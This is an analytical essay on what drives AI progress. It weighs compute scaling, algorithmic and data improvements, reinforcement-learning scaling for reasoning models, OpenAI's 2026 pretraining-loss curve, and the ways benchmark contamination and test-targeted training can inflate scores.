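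Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM came to 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer supplied a factor of 352, the Chinchilla split 3.7, and everything else 2.6. In logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up

$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%$$

and the switch to the Transformer alone makes up 72%. The remaining gap to 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, which better data, tokenizers and small unmeasured improvements might fill.

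The 88% depends on extrapolating from LSTM runs of around 10¹⁷ operations to a budget about 100,000 times as large. If the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curve still passes through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the logarithmic gain. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. But the tests used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers are probably at their best on long texts. Cunningham and colleagues say that this work proves "conclusively" that the standard model of algorithmic progress is wrong. There is good evidence that the gap widens over the tested range, but its size in 2023 remains a guess.

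One assumption may even understate how much depends on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that the factor of 2 assumed for mixture-of-experts is constant. Two later studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰.

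If the gains from innovations depend on scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on the reference method. Suppose a laboratory trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its efficiency would improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, even though the laboratory had invented nothing. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency would always be twice as high, so the measured rate of progress would be zero. A claim that algorithms improve threefold a year is therefore incomplete without the reference method and the growth rate of compute.

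Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT study to illustrate the effect of compute. With compute rising as it did historically, algorithmic efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it grew only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so progress after that would have been far slower.

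### What separates the best recent models

The MIT experiments compare designs from before and after 2017. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ask a similar question about 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the regression

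$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ covers progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν covers the developer's own advantage, and ε covers the rest. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%.

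Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Shared progress between the first and last periods adds 0.69, which is equivalent to using about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a model from the last. In these estimates, all of this gain came between the first and middle periods, so they don't support a steady annual rate.

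At the frontier, the best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, or 3.7 tenfold steps. At 0.79 log-odds per step, the predicted gain from compute is 2.9, which alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 89%. The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is equivalent to 0.875 of a step and adds 0.7, which alone would have raised the score to about 46%. The actual gain was 2.5, less than predicted from compute alone, mainly because Llama 2 scored well above what the regression predicted for a model of its size and developer, while GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

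This conclusion depends heavily on the 0.79 estimate, which is an average over mostly small models. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, and shared progress added 0.80. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute adds about 1.7, so compute contributes about twice as much as shared progress at the frontier, instead of four times as much.

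The compute figures are uncertain as well. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so the 5,000-fold increase relies on an outside estimate. In a version of the analysis that excludes models with such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model in the last period, and compute contributes 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. Even this may overstate compute's contribution. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the compute listed for it is consistent with counting all 671 billion. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four times Llama 2's total rather than eighty times. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 has the same flaw, the 5,000-fold figure is also too high.

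Across all 809 models, compute explains much less of the variation in scores. A Shapley decomposition attributes 32% to compute, 14% to the developer, and less than 10% to shared progress, leaving almost half unexplained. This is compatible with a large role for compute at the frontier, because the sample contains many models of similar size that differ in other ways. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio is 186. Some of that variation must be due to skill, but some probably comes from developers tuning some models for the subject being tested.

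Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the return to compute had changed over their period, as it would if new methods were scale-dependent. It rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate effect. This agrees with the MIT result, since nearly all the models they studied are Transformers and the Retro Transformer scaled almost as well as the modern one.

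The study offers little evidence about the latest systems. It relies mainly on one benchmark and ends in March 2025, long before the models behind the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Its compute figures leave out reinforcement learning and inference, so the study excluded ten reasoning models. Adding them back reduced the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, although compute remained the largest factor.

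### The dispute over catch-up progress

Efficiency matters more below the frontier. In January 2023, a Google model needed about 10^23.1 operations to score just over 15% on MMLU-Pro. Within about two years, an Nvidia model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better with 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. These reductions measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls.

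Some estimates of catch-up progress are far higher than the threefold annual gain implied by Ho and colleagues' work. A 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, listed by Epoch AI, has a median of 16-fold a year. Scher's own best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. For a given score, Scher finds the first model to reach it and the later models that did so with less compute, then fits a line. Part of the difference is legitimate, because Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, while newer models also benefit from better post-training.

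The critics' main objection is that each line is based on only a handful of models. At one level of performance, Scher's method gave a gain of about 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. More likely, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of performance. The first model to reach a score often does, because a developer can get there early by using a lot of compute, and the next model then looks like a breakthrough.

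The measured rate of progress also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied a threshold method to image recognition. They found that the compute required for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while over the same years the compute required for 88%, close to the best result of the time, halved every 0.67 months.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is harder to classify. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. This omission is reasonable if a government wants to know how soon other groups could build a dangerous model, since the teacher already exists. But it is misleading in an estimate of how fast the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing, because a distilled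 model normally does not surpass the best available teacher. Reasoning models raise a similar problem, since they reduce training compute by using more at inference. Much of the dispute would disappear if researchers specified which of these questions each estimate was meant to answer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to make the measure of ability less arbitrary. Its formula gives a model a score of 50% when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. The paper's estimates of efficiency growth still range from about 6-fold to 20-fold a year, depending on the method, and reliable compute figures are still scarce.

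In a newer experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided that shortage by training every model themselves. They combined publicly known training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, used up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, gave 3.7. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web and trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

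The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold, which again overstates the total.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss relative to an LSTM, with compute rising, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
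| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Scher, median | Least compute that reaches a fixed score | 16× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The lowest figures come from controlled experiments and the highest from observed models. Selection bias and distillation probably push the observed figures up, while the experiments' small scale and lack of post-training push the experimental figures down. Epoch AI reports a result in between, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. This implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Models have therefore improved at a fixed compute budget, and a several-fold gain each year is plausible,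 but the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

Patel and Han's result also raises doubts about the term "algorithmic progress". *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Ho finds this partly persuasive. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain it. But careful selection of text may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helpful on small compute budgets and harmful on large ones. Patel and Han's 12.0 could therefore shrink at the scale of a commercial model, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

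### How compute and ideas can both be essential

The MIT extrapolation implies that a laboratory restricted to LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about 350 times the compute to match an early Transformer. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer's advantage was equivalent to roughly four years of that growth. Yet in the smallest models tested, the advantage was less than eightfold, even with all the later improvements included. The 350-fold gain can therefore be credited to both compute and the Transformer, because most of it disappears at small scale and an LSTM with the same compute would not have had it.

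The share of progress attributed to compute therefore depends on the counterfactual. By the MIT extrapolation, if methods had stopped improving in 2016, developers in 2023 would have needed more than 3,000 times as much compute to reach the same results. If compute had instead stopped growing at the level of the small experiments, all the known improvements in methods combined would have reduced the compute needed for a given result by less than a factor of 100.

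Some ideas do not show up in these measurements. Patel and Han argue that recent work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Bigger training runs can fail because gradients explode, memory runs out or the process becomes too slow to finish. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes the attention calculation to use a chip's memory better. It saves time without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 by definition. Without such ideas, much of the growth in compute that the regressions count as scaling might not have been possible.

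The results do not fully support any side in the debate about human-level AI. The role of compute at the frontier supports the strict scaling view, but a field that had only scaled up its 2016 methods would have fallen years behind. Supporters of the incremental view have to explain why a decade of small changes to the architecture contributed so little in the MIT experiments, though better data may have supplied the steady improvement their view needs. Supporters of the new-ideas view can point out that one change outweighed all the others, but that change was a new combination of known parts.

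The same uncertainty affects forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Past progress at fixed compute now looks slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, which is a reason to expect a slowdown. But Forethought notes that today's compute budgets may also have made new scale-dependent methods worth finding, including some that nobody could have noticed in smaller models. Researchers could still discover those methods if their budgets stopped growing, and past rates of progress are little guide to how many there are. Ho adds that AI capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

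## Whether progress since 2024 is still scaling

Most measurements of algorithmic progress end by early 2025 and leave out reinforcement learning and inference compute. Laboratories rapidly expanded both from September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. AI progress sped up at about the same time. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks they can complete, and progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. April is five months before o1 was announced, so either reasoning models are not the whole explanation or the estimated date is slightly wrong.

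### How a reasoning model learns and answers

Developers start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on worked examples so that it answers in a usable form. They then collect tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. The model attempts each task several times, writing its reasoning before its answer. The program scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the updated model then tries more tasks.

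One popular algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r is the reward, and A determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an A of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

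In this stage nobody shows the model how to reason, and in the simplest version the checker grades only the answer. Training reinforces a habit, such as checking an intermediate result, if attempts that include it succeed more often. Long reasoning often helps, so models learn to write more of it.

Writing more also lets the model do more computation. A network performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token, which limits what it can work out in one pass. When it writes an intermediate result down, the result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model can build on it. Developers can also spend inference compute on parallel attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a checker can recognize a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

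$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 10% success rate, 20 attempts give an 88% chance. The real gain is smaller because one model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it.

### New method or known parts

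By the critics' standard, the reasoning model is a recombination of existing methods, because every main component of this recipe existed before o1. Ronald Williams published a basic algorithm for reinforcing successful samples in 1992. Game-playing programs had long learned from an automatic signal, the result of the game. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a simplified version of an OpenAI algorithm from 2017.

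The answer is less clear under Arthur's test of whether a technology works on a different principle. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while this stage rewards it for getting the right result. That was a large change for language models, but the network stayed much the same, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already used the principle in 2016.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, counts the shift to reinforcement learning as scaling. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reprints a passage in which he says that sometimes "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". Pretraining was the main thing being scaled from 2020 to 2023, and reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. But if the thing being scaled can change, almost any success can count as a success for scaling.

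The claim that existing methods are enough depends on the date used to define "existing". Someone who held in 2020 that GPT-3's recipe was enough can still say that pretraining alone would eventually have reached human level, but can't cite reasoning models as evidence. If the recipe is instead fixed at the end of 2024, it can include reinforcement learning, but its supporters then have to show that more reinforcement learning keeps helping.

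The incremental view did better. Christiano had included reinforcement learning in his 2016 sketch, and Patel's Believer had described much of this training loop in 2023, so its supporters did not have to revise it afterwards to fit the result. Supporters of the new-ideas view can either count reasoning models as one of the missing ideas and say what else is missing, or call them existing methods with more compute. The second option weakens their case, because it concedes that existing methods were enough for gold-medal mathematics.

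The "more compute" critique doesn't fit the published research on this stage well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blog post about a paper of the same name, says that few people published experiments on scaling, though many praised it. It describes many 2025 papers that made small changes to the algorithm and tested them at very small scale. It also says that the software frameworks differed in so many details that researchers could hardly run clean ablations, and that conflicting findings sometimes appeared back to back.

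### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming, but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had not published the compute figures, so this is an outside estimate.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training so useful that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total by a factor of about nine. The tenfold saving in pretraining is an estimate based on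 limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, more suitable tasks and more time, while Anthropic's models were ahead in programming. GPT-5 is therefore only weak evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, since OpenAI had found something cheaper to scale.

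In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, yet they improved greatly. This is better evidence against measuring progress by the size of the final training run than against scaling itself, because other kinds of compute were growing much faster. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, also rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final run was smaller. Including the compute used by larger models to write training data for smaller ones would show still more scaling over the same period.

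Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large to expand cheaply. The little public evidence available is consistent with that prediction. According to *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for three months, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times GPT-4's. The speed and duration are guesses, but a run anywhere near that size would mark a return to larger training runs.

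### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the gains available from reinforcement learning for little compute were nearly exhausted. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built on the same base. With reasoning of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from its ability, gained in training, to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

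Ord then compares the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so he concludes that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

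That figure is rounded up, since a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase gives 60 points after about a 4,000-fold increase. A later chart shows o1 and its successor, o3, rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps, which implies about a 7,000-fold increase for the same 60 points. By either estimate, training needs far more extra compute than inference for the same gain. Comparisons between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5, suggest a similar ratio, with ten times the reinforcement learning giving about the same gain as three times the reasoning tokens.

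The training was still a bargain while it was small. If r is the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute, expanding the first tenfold multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

At r = 0.01 the factor is 1.09, and at r = 1 it is 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached r = 1 by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading laboratories were not far behind. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this stage became too expensive.

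Ord's comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, the same gain would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord calculates that such an increase from Grok 4's level would use five years of the world's electricity production. This estimate combines two rough conversion rates from different kinds of system, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but even a thousandfold increase would be very expensive.

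Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The slopes behind it come from a few points on charts OpenAI made without scales, although Ord found a later version with relative numbers. Better algorithms and tasks can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. If the same held for o1, Ord's 10,000-fold figure would fall to about 100-fold.

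The reply also disputes how long inference costs will stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips contribute to these savings. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, though, because developers can make small models score well more easily than they can make them reliable.

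A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. If costs double faster, each hour of work is becoming more expensive. The comparison would show whether the trend is affordable, but a rising cost would not by itself show that models are using more tokens because their thinking hasn't improved.

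Two other sources fit Ord's account. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures of progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, did not. That benchmark allows only five submissions and no outside tools, so models have less chance to benefit from working longer. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if reinforcement learning was only catching up with pretraining in scale, the speed-up would happen once and bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

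If Ord is right, the strict view in its late-2024 form has a problem, because enlarging that recipe soon yields very little per dollar. The incremental view can still hold if researchers keep finding better tasks and algorithms. Ord also treated it as settled that the gains from scaling pretraining had stalled, but a year later OpenAI's own figures showed that its pretraining had since begun to improve again.

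### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, in support of a proposal for shared limits on AI development. It measured 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct next token of about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

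These figures separate pretraining from everything that follows it. OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning, and long reasoning at inference does not lower it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining-loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

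The loss fell less steadily during the slow period than the first line suggests. At 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. Losses began falling again with GPT-5.3.

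This is hard to reconcile with any view in which lower pretraining loss drives all progress. But it does not show that pretraining compute had stopped growing, because laboratories often accept a higher loss to get a smaller model. Patel and Han report that frontier laboratories train on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, since a smaller model takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning and after release. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of how much this raises the loss. At Chinchilla's compute, a model a tenth of the size trained on ten times the text has a loss about 0.21 above the floor instead of 0.16. A laboratory using the recommended ratio could reach the higher loss with less than a fifth of the compute. But the smaller model needs only a tenth of the computation for each token it generates, which is worthwhile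 if it generates thousands of tokens before answering.

A change in tokenizer may also have hidden some progress. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for it. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the code as well as before has a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of that size would outweigh the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It could not explain the fall in loss in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

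### Why the loss began to fall faster

The acceleration could have come from more training compute, from better methods, or from training data that more closely resembled the test code. More than one may be true. OpenAI's chart gives a loss and a date for each model, which is not enough to tell them apart. Two further measurements would help:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss on unrelated text |
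|---|---|---|
| More compute, same recipe | New models lie on the old curve | Also falls |
| Better methods or generally better data | New models lie below the old curve | Also falls |
| Training data closer to the test code | New models lie below the old curve | Falls less |

Raschka asks for the first of these, the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, even a precise loss can't be converted into compute. If the compute exponent is 0.18, as in the corrected Chinchilla law, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3 times the compute if the floor is zero, 13 times if it is 0.5, and 40 times if it is 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this code, and the exponent may also differ. For the same reason, a loss falling seven times as fast does not mean effective compute is growing seven times as fast.

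The data allow a better test of the third explanation, though only an indirect one. Toby Ord objected that developers now train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code may exaggerate general progress. Ivanov measured the loss of open models on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous mixture, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This is evidence against a large distortion from using code in general. It doesn't rule out that newer OpenAI models have seen more text that resembles OpenAI's own code. The company also acknowledges that its sample is small.

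gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an account that combines the first two explanations, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used the computing power it had meanwhile acquired for several larger runs. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months, so the timing fits.

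If this is what happened, the recent rate partly reflects a backlog and will not last. The loss fell from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, and that average may be a better guide to future progress than the recent 0.156. The account is plausible, but it rests on public remarks and on guesses about when each model was trained.

If larger runs caused the fall and the recipe barely changed, that would be the best evidence for the strict view since GPT-3. If the cause was two years of accumulated small improvements, that would be a good example of the incremental view. A closer match between training and test data would support neither. Outsiders also cannot rule out a new kind of method, because OpenAI has not published its recipe. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not think scaling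 the present recipe is enough.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, so the improvement is not unique to OpenAI. He calls the loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code, does not affect the loss.

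*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If the scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose frontier has risen by about 16.6 points a year, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of frontier progress. Since o3 also uses far more inference compute per answer, the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning would have achieved with short answers.

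One pair of models can mislead, and Ivanov's regression on open-weight reasoning models provides a broader estimate. It predicts a model's score S from its base model's loss ℓ and its release date t:

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ell + \beta_2 t$$

The coefficient β₂, the yearly gain among models with equal losses, is 52% of the yearly gain at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov adjusted the losses to remove the effect of how each model divides text, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Restricting the analysis to models from one laboratory can change the estimate, though 52% stays within the error range. The models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the result may not hold for the leading laboratories' closed models.

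A strict pretraining-only view predicts no gain at a fixed loss, so even the low end of the interval counts against it. At the upper end, lower loss could still explain part of the gain, so the result doesn't support the claim that pretraining has stopped mattering. The result fits the incremental view, but 20% or 90% would have fitted it too, so this may be only weak evidence for that view.

The 52% doesn't measure how much progress came from new ideas, because developers can lower the loss with more compute or with better methods and data. They can also raise scores at a fixed loss through more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better algorithms or training on the outputs of stronger models. Someone whose strict view includes reinforcement learning could therefore attribute part of both the 52% and the remainder to scaling. Adding each model's post-training compute and reasoning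 length to the regression would test that claim, but the leading laboratories have been reluctant to publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

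## What benchmark gains show about general ability

Most of the evidence on recent progress relies on benchmark scores, including Ivanov's finding that open models kept improving at a fixed loss. A benchmark is only a sample of tasks, and its score matters to this debate only if it predicts how a model will do on tasks outside the sample. A new model can score higher because its general ability has improved. But the developer may also have trained it for that kind of test, the answers may have been in its training data, or the tester may have run it in a better harness. These explanations predict different results when someone changes the test:

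| Explanation | New questions in the same format | Unfamiliar tasks that need the same skills | Same questions in a different harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general ability | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly remains |
| Training aimed at the test | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly remains |
| Leaked answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain mostly remains |
| Better harness | Gain remains | Depends on how specialized the harness is | Gain disappears |

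Several of these explanations can apply to the same model, so the practical problem is to find out how much of the gain each accounts for.

### Leaked answers

A developer can look for leaked answers by comparing its training data with the test. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models that learn to work in the command line, researchers checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They searched for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

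Outsiders can't do this when the training data is secret, so they test the model's memory instead. One method hides part of a test item, such as an answer option, and asks the model to restore it. A model that restores details it could not have worked out has probably seen the item. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models of early 2026 restored the hidden part much less often for newly generated questions than for established benchmarks. They still restored some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a success rate on an established benchmark means little without new questions for comparison.

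Leaks also affect the open models that much published research builds on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for those items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A paper that starts from such a model has the same problem, even if its own training data is clean.

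*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a secret test question may come from a public source that the model has read. A forecasting question is also worthless if the model's training data extends past the event. The paper recommends that testers decide in advance on changes that should not affect the difficulty, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant clause, and report scores on both the original and changed versions. A model that does much better on the original wording probably remembers it. But this check can miss questions that are new but so familiar in structure that the model no longer needs the reasoning they were meant to test.

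### Training aimed at the test

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses school math to illustrate the problem. A model that has seen three math problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can treat the next one as a familiar pattern. Neither model has seen the answer in advance, and developers have good reasons to train models on tasks that people want done. But it is hard to compare two models that had different amounts of this practice.

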